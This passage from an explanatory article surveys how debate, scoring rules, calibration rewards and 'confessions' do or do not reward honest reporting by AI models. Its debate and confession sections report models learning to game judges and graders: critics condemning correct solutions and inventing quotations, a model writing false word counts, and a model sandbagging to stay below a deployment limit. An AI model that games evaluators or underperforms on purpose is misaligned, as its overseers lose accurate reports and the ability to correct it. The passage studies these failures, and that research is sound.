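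In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment without a tight limit on critiques. They trained Qwen3-30B on competition maths problems, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose further with a critic than without one, though not as far as with verified answers. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh language. In debates with four turns, the critic sometimes agreed at first that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. With a stronger judge, the same behaviour developed more slowly.

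Solutions improved even as the judge became less reliable because the training method compares each solution's reward with those of other attempts at the same problem, so only the differences matter. Suppose the critic's attacks reduce the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 80% to 20%, and of incorrect ones from 40% to 5%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive a higher reward on average than incorrect ones. The difference in acceptance rates has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 15, and if it disappeared, training would no longer favor correct solutions.

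The two experiments led to different conclusions about reward hacking, and the word limits are only one possible reason. Kenton and colleagues also used harder problems and more capable models. Wells and colleagues report a single run of each design. They blame the rules of the debate, which reward the critic only for rejections and let it speak last. They suggest penalizing the critic for spurious objections or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

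Letting the solver reply to the critic may also help. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its reasoning step and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could respond, the judge became more reliable and accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge, even though the rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations.

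### Critics with no reward for winning

A critic can also help without being trained to win. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) used critics that were free to agree or disagree with a solution. It tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming and logic problems, and compared debate with letting the solver argue for its answer unopposed. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference.

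In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the others, the critic had no such advantage and the judge stopped checking. For example, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but only 16–31% with one, when it tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of testing it. A June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added maths problems and found that debate helps only if the judge is above some ability threshold.

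Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these tests, unlike in training with the weakened judge. The critics had no reward for bluffing and rarely invented objections, so the solver had little to correct, which may explain the result.

It is unclear how much to train the critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by picking the most persuasive of up to 20 drafts on ten programming problems. Selecting solutions against the judge alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic removed that effect. Also selecting the critic's best drafts brought only a small gain, which could be due to chance. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that training the critic alongside the solver was essential.

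### Accuracy is not honesty

All these experiments measure whether final answers or verdicts are correct, not whether a model reports what it believes. Wells and colleagues say they would rather have measured honesty but found it harder to define. The final answer is also an incomplete measure of accuracy, because a solver can reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

In maths, a solver that tries to be right and one that tries to be honest will usually give the same answer, so rising accuracy is some evidence that debate doesn't reward deliberate errors. It is weaker evidence about debate on questions where the judge has a strong prior opinion or where no answer key exists. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to see through plausible or flattering arguments on such questions.

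The critics provide more direct evidence about honesty, and most of it is discouraging. Kenton and colleagues separately used the answer key to train a critic to label solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. The model was therefore capable of recognizing many correct solutions, yet in debate training it learned to attack nearly all of them. Rewarding a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether for or against the solution, worked only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

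Since one model played both roles, the training that made its solutions more accurate also taught it to write misleading critiques. It is unknown whether this carries over to the model's answers to ordinary questions. Running the MASK benchmark before and after debate training would be one way to find out.

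## Which ways of combining evaluators preserve truthful reporting

Debate training failed when critics learned to mislead the judge. In several earlier cases, though, honesty was no longer rewarded even though every evaluator was sound. Whether a combination of evaluators still rewards honesty depends on who picks the evaluator, when they pick it, and whether each evaluator favours honesty every time or only on average.

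A proper scoring rule favours honesty only on average. If the day turns out dry, a forecaster who honestly gave a 70% chance of rain would have scored better by saying 0%. By contrast, if several reward models all rank the honest answer first on every prompt, taking the lowest score for each answer still favours the honest one. With scoring rules, taking the minimum generally preserves honesty only if each rule's scores are averaged over outcomes first. The pessimistic forecaster does this, but U-calibration error does not.

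Truthful reporting also depends on whether reporters can influence how they are evaluated. A forecaster whose report determines the scoring rule can change the report to get a more generous rule. A labeler has influence under a max-min objective because their answers shape one of the reward models. Robust forecasting has a different problem, because each plausible chance of rain makes a different report optimal.

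The table assumes that each evaluator, used alone, would make honest reporting the best strategy. It also assumes that the reporter wants to get the highest expected score or, if there is a prize, to win it.

| Way of combining | What decides, and when | Is honesty still optimal? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Weights that the designer sets in advance | Yes | The weights don't depend on the report or the outcome |
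| Random draw | Chance | Yes | The odds don't depend on the report or the outcome |
| Lowest expected score | The reporter's own pessimism, before the outcome | Yes | She judges every rule by the same belief |
| Pointwise minimum | The scores, after the outcome or for each answer | Not in general | Safe if every evaluator favours honesty every time, or if the same one always gives the honest report its lowest score |
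| Median of scores | The scores, after the outcome | Not in general | Safe if the designer could take the median of expected scores |
| Prize for the top score | Rivals' scores, after the outcome | No | A suitable lottery restores honesty |
| Approval threshold | The report, before the outcome | No | A well-placed cut-off still leads to the right decisions |
| Reporter's choice | The reporter, before the outcome | Yes | Every rule on the list is proper |

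Using the median score instead of the minimum can produce exactly the same distortion, even though a median ignores extreme scores. In the forecaster's case, rules A and B led a forecaster with a belief of 50% to report 25%. Suppose a third rule always scores 10 points less than A. It always gives the lowest score, so the median is the lower of A and B, and the best report is again 25%. Medians keep reporting honest when labelers report ideal points on a line, but that result concerns people's preferences over a shared outcome and doesn't carry over to scores.

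### Letting the reporter choose the rule

Suppose a designer lets a forecaster choose one of several proper scoring rules before the outcome is known. Under each rule, she maximizes her expected score by reporting honestly, so she chooses the rule that gives her honest report the highest expected score and then reports honestly.

The convexity theorem leads to the same conclusion. Let Gᵢ(p) be the expected score from reporting honestly under rule i at belief p, and let G(p) be the highest of these scores. For any two beliefs a and b, let m = (1 − w)a + wb be a belief between them.

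1. Let k be the rule that is best at m, so that G(m) = Gₖ(m).
2. Rule k is proper, so Gₖ is convex and Gₖ(m) ≤ (1 − w)Gₖ(a) + wGₖ(b).
3. G is never below Gₖ, so G(m) ≤ (1 − w)G(a) + wG(b).

G is therefore convex. The designer can also choose the rule for the forecaster, by using whichever one would give the highest expected score if her report were true. The expected score of any report, as a function of her belief, is then a line that touches G at that report and never rises above G, which is what properness requires.

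If the designer picks the higher-scoring of rules A and C from the earlier example, a forecaster who believes 50% and reports it is scored by rule A and expects −0.25. If she reports 27%, she is scored by rule C and expects −0.51. When the designer picked the lower-scoring rule instead, the same misreport raised her expected score.

The designer must choose between A and B before the outcome is known. If the designer waits to see the weather and then pays the higher of the two, a forecaster who believes 50% does best by reporting 75%, because an error costs three times as much on a rainy day as on a dry one.

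Reporter's choice can also encourage forecasters to gather information. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) look for the bounded proper rule that gives a forecaster the most to gain from doing so. One of their applications is peer grading, in which a student predicts the marks that teaching staff will give an essay on several criteria. Suppose there are ten criteria, each with a 50% chance of a pass, and careful reading has a 10% chance of revealing each verdict. On each criterion, the student scores 1 for rating the correct verdict more likely and 0 otherwise. If the teacher averages the ten scores, careful reading raises the student's expected score from 0.50 to 0.55. If the student can choose which single criterion counts, careful reading raises it to 0.83, because there is a 65% chance of learning at least one verdict.

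Li and colleagues prove that a rule of this kind always provides at least an eighth of the strongest possible incentive, and its advantage over averaging can grow in proportion to the number of criteria. But the student has no reason to take care over the other nine predictions, since they don't affect the score. Mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule for every criterion would fix that.

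Reporter's choice is risky when evaluators can be wrong. A language model that could choose its own reward model would do best to pick the one it could gain the most from fooling, so one flawed reward model would be enough to stop the whole list from rewarding honesty. Under the pointwise minimum, the risk is instead that one reward model underrates an honest answer.

### One prize for the best score

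Forecasting tournaments often use a proper scoring rule but reward only the top scorers. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example of how this discourages honesty. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her chance of winning, as she sees it, to 80%.

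Competitors do think this way. Andrew Landgraf, whose entry won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results, told the organizers that he had modelled the games and his rivals' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize.

Changing the scoring rule can't fully solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly optimal if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. If there is only one event and the rivals' forecasts are fixed, a report can lead to only four results: the forecaster always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so some false reports must do as well as the truth.

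Their solution is a lottery. Let Rᵢ be forecaster i's score under a proper rule with values between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (x − q)². With n forecasters, the chance that forecaster i wins the prize is

(1/n) × (1 + Rᵢ − the average of the other forecasters' scores)

These chances of winning are never negative and add up to 1. A forecaster can't change her rivals' scores, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her own expected score, which she does by reporting honestly. Dividing each score by everyone's total would also give valid chances, but the total depends on the outcome, so forecasters would again gain by distorting their reports.

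In the example, the forecaster who believes 80% now estimates her chance of winning at 50.5% if she reports honestly and 49.4% if she reports 95%. But even if 80% is correct, she is barely more likely to win than a less accurate rival. Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no contest between two forecasters on a single event can give the more accurate one a larger advantage while still rewarding honesty.

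The proposal for many events is to hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches certainty, but this can take many events when the forecasters are close in accuracy. With events like the one in the example, the better forecaster would have about an 84% chance of winning after 10,000 events. Strict honesty also requires forecasters to believe that learning about one event wouldn't change their forecasts for another.

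### When a report also earns approval

A report can affect the reporter's future as well as her score. Suppose an AI agent states its confidence that a plan will succeed. A proper scoring rule rewards the accuracy of that number, and the same number determines whether the agent may act without supervision. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse an agent that values approval for its own sake. If approval is worth g points of quadratic score and a(q) is the chance that report q earns it, an agent with belief p chooses the report that maximizes

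g × a(q) − (q − p)²

If a(q) rises linearly with the report, the distortion is easy to undo. With g = 0.09 and a(q) = q, every agent except those already close to 100% reports 4.5 percentage points above its belief, and the designer can subtract the difference. But this rule, which economists call affine, leads to poor decisions, because an agent with a 30% chance of success would still get approval about a third of the time.

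Suppose the designer wants to approve exactly those plans with at least a 40% chance of success. Setting the cut-off at 40% fails, because any agent that believes its chance is at least 10% would gain by claiming 40%. Lovén and Tarkoma set the cut-off at the report where claiming it would cost a borderline agent exactly what approval is worth. Here that is

0.4 + √0.09 = 0.7

An agent that believes 30% would lose 0.16 by claiming 70%, which is more than approval is worth, so it reports honestly and the designer turns it down. An agent that believes 50% would lose only 0.04, so it claims 70% and gets approval. Every decision is correct, but all agents with beliefs between 40% and 70% claim 70%, so anyone who uses those reports as forecasts will be misled.

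Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a cut-off of this kind exists for every strictly proper scoring rule, as long as the reward for approval is small enough that a borderline agent wouldn't gain even by claiming 100%. In the example, the limit on that reward is 0.36 points. The right cut-off depends on the scoring rule but not on how common each belief is. Under another strictly proper scoring rule they examine, it is about 62%.

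The designer doesn't need an abrupt cut-off. In the example, the decisions are the same if the chance of approval rises in a straight line from zero at a report of 55% to certainty at 70%. Any gentler slope leads to some wrong decisions, although the loss is tiny when the slope is only slightly too gentle.

The designer needs to know how much the agent values approval. If approval were worth 0.16 points instead of 0.09, the 70% cut-off would approve every agent that believed its chance was at least 30%. For an AI system, this value may be hard to measure, and it could change with training. If the designer can deduct the exact value of approval from each approved agent's score, honest reporting becomes optimal again. The designer still has to know that value, and the decisions don't improve, but everyone else gets an honest forecast.

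### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecaster may try to influence a decision even if she has no stake in it, because some outcomes are easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One kind of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster does best by reporting exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.13. Any higher forecast would trigger the care and make death unlikely, so her expected score would be below −0.41.

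If the hospital asks for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and scores only the one for the option it takes, the forecaster can still gain by lying. If she is honest, the hospital gives the extra care and her expected score is −0.16. If she says that the risk is 90% without the extra care and 95% with it, the hospital withholds it and her expected score is −0.09. Othman and Sandholm proved that, with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when the hospital always takes the option that looks best.

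Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and pay each one her own score minus the average of the others' scores:

Sᵢ − average of Sⱼ over the other forecasters

This is the same subtraction that gives forecasters a reason to report honestly in the prize lottery. If one forecaster steers the hospital towards a more predictable option, everyone's score improves, so the subtraction cancels her gain. She can beat the others only by being more accurate about the option the hospital takes.

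In one version, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast for each option. If both forecasters claim that extra care leads to a 95% risk, each receives 0. If one switches to the honest 20%, the hospital gives the care. Her expected score is then −0.16 and her rival's is −0.72, so she receives the difference, 0.56, which makes the shared lie unstable. Hudson proves that the decision-maker takes the truly best option in every equilibrium, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve this.

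Competition alone did not make debate informative, because the debaters' payoffs depended only on the judge's verdict. Here the scores depend on the outcome. But only the chosen option has an outcome, so evaluators have less incentive to report honestly on the others. A decision-maker willing to choose at random among several acceptable options can strengthen that incentive for those options without ever choosing a disastrous one.

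Hudson tested zero-sum training in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training let a model learn to influence the decision. With ordinary training, the model became more accurate about the action taken but less accurate across all the actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, accuracy and results both kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same things. One version of the experiment relaxed this assumption slightly by adding random differences between the competing predictions, and the method worked just as well. How to handle forecasters with different information remains an open problem.

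### Forecasters who dislike risk

Everything in the table except the prize assumes that the reporter cares only about her average score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows that a reporter who also dislikes risk can prefer to misreport, even under a strictly proper rule. For example, an analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success receives 100 × [1 − (x − q)²] dollars, where q is the probability she reports and x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. Reporting 75% pays $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, an average of $81.25. Reporting 50% pays $75 either way, and she will choose it if she dislikes risk enough.

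Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that this pull towards 50% is general for yes-or-no events when the rule treats both outcomes alike. The more risk-averse the forecaster, the closer her report is to 50%. For the log score and a standard model of risk aversion, they derive the report exactly:

q = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(1/(1 + αb)))

where α measures her risk aversion and b is the size of the stakes. If αb = 1, someone who believes 90% reports 75%. Cutting the stakes to a tenth brings her report up to 88%. Smaller stakes don't help everyone, though. If a forecaster's aversion to risk depends on the size of a gamble relative to her wealth, scaling the payments may change nothing or even make the shading worse.

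In the model that Liu and Saona use, a forecaster with risk aversion θ values an uncertain payment Z at

−(1/θ) log E[e^(−θZ)]

This is the formula Hahami and colleagues used to combine reward models, with outcomes in place of reward models. As θ grows, it approaches the lowest payment that could occur. An extremely risk-averse forecaster therefore judges her own pay by the worst possible outcome, even if the designer uses only one rule.

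A designer who knows θ can correct for it. For example, the designer can pay

−(1/θ) log(1 + (x − q)²)

In this model, the forecaster's satisfaction with a payment Z is −e^(−θZ), which here equals −1 − (x − q)². This is the quadratic score minus a constant, so honesty is optimal again.

If the designer doesn't know θ, ordinary payments can elicit very little. Liu and Saona prove that, leaving aside reports of 0% and 100%, a rule that is proper at every level of risk aversion must either ignore the report or be a rescaled zero-one score, which reveals only which side of 50% the forecaster's belief is on.

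A lottery in which the score determines the chance of winning a fixed prize avoids the problem, because everyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance, however much they dislike risk. The forecasting contest designed by Witkowski and colleagues also has this advantage.

### Rewarding accuracy and honest confidence together

A weighted average of scores preserves honest reporting only if the reporter can influence those scores only through its report. A language model chooses its answer as well as its stated confidence, so it can also influence whether the answer is correct, which is what the confidence is scored against. If only the confidence score were rewarded, the model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and honestly stating 0% confidence in it.

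*Beyond Binary Rewards* prevents this by adding a point to the quadratic score when the answer is correct. An honest model's expected reward is then p², where p is the chance that its answer is right, so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more on average.

The log score fails this test, although it is strictly proper. The expected reward for an honest model becomes

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

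If a model earns 1 for a correct answer plus the log score of its stated confidence, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence earns 0. The model scores better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The log score's penalties have no limit, so no fixed reward for correctness can always outweigh them. With any bounded proper score, a large enough correctness reward removes the incentive to answer wrongly.

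The weights therefore matter more here than they do for a forecaster. Any fixed weights keep the model's stated confidence honest, but some reward a deliberately wrong answer. If the developer halves the correctness reward but leaves the confidence penalty unchanged, an honest model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.15 − 0.21 = −0.06, and would again score higher by deliberately answering wrongly.

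The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. One set of training questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers had removed some of those paragraphs. They compared the combined reward with a reward for correctness alone. The table gives the expected calibration error per question.

| Training and test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, combined reward | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, combined reward |
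|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on multi-paragraph questions, tested on similar ones | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| The same models, tested on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Trained on maths, tested on maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The combined reward barely reduced accuracy and made the model's stated confidence much more reliable. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting alone, by asking the correctness-trained model to think about its uncertainty, lowered its calibration error on the multi-paragraph questions from 0.37 to 0.34.

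An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. On some of those datasets, the model's confidence levels for mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 100%. Calibration is also only indirect evidence of honesty, since a model could be sincerely overconfident.

### Scoring honesty separately

Another option is to reward honesty separately from the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers as usual, then writes a second output called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can admit it without losing the reward it gained by cheating.

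Rewarding the answer and the confession separately removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers. If OpenAI added the confession's score to the answer's reward, the model might learn to give wrong answers that were easy to confess to.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher, because the model behaved well in some cases. OpenAI found that most of the failures to confess came from confusion, as when the model hadn't noticed its mistake. By the definition used for forecasters, a confession that omits an unnoticed mistake is honest but inaccurate.

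The confession grader can make mistakes too, so the method needs a reason for the model not to learn to fool it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to get a good score. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The model then scores higher on average by cheating. When it writes its confession, a denial might also fool the grader 50% of the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the grader can easily check a specific admission. If an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time, it scores higher on average than a denial.

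An experiment with a weak grader supports this argument. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the grader was bad at counting words. The model learned to put a false word count after each sentence, and the grader increasingly accepted answers that broke the rules. Although the same weak grader also scored the confessions, the confessions became more honest over training, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

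In a later training run, confessions of bad behaviour improved on most tests but appeared to get worse on one for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The model had been told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. It often admitted submitting wrong answers without saying it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases, but these confessions show that a true confession can leave out the motive.

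OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little data and computing power for training. Confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it, and a model may answer honestly only about what the confession asks for. The argument that confessions will be honest also depends on admissions being easier to check than denials. If a model misbehaves in a way that people can't detect, the grader may find a claim that "nothing went wrong" as hard to check as the original answer. A model that can predict which denials the grader will accept would then have much less reason to confess.
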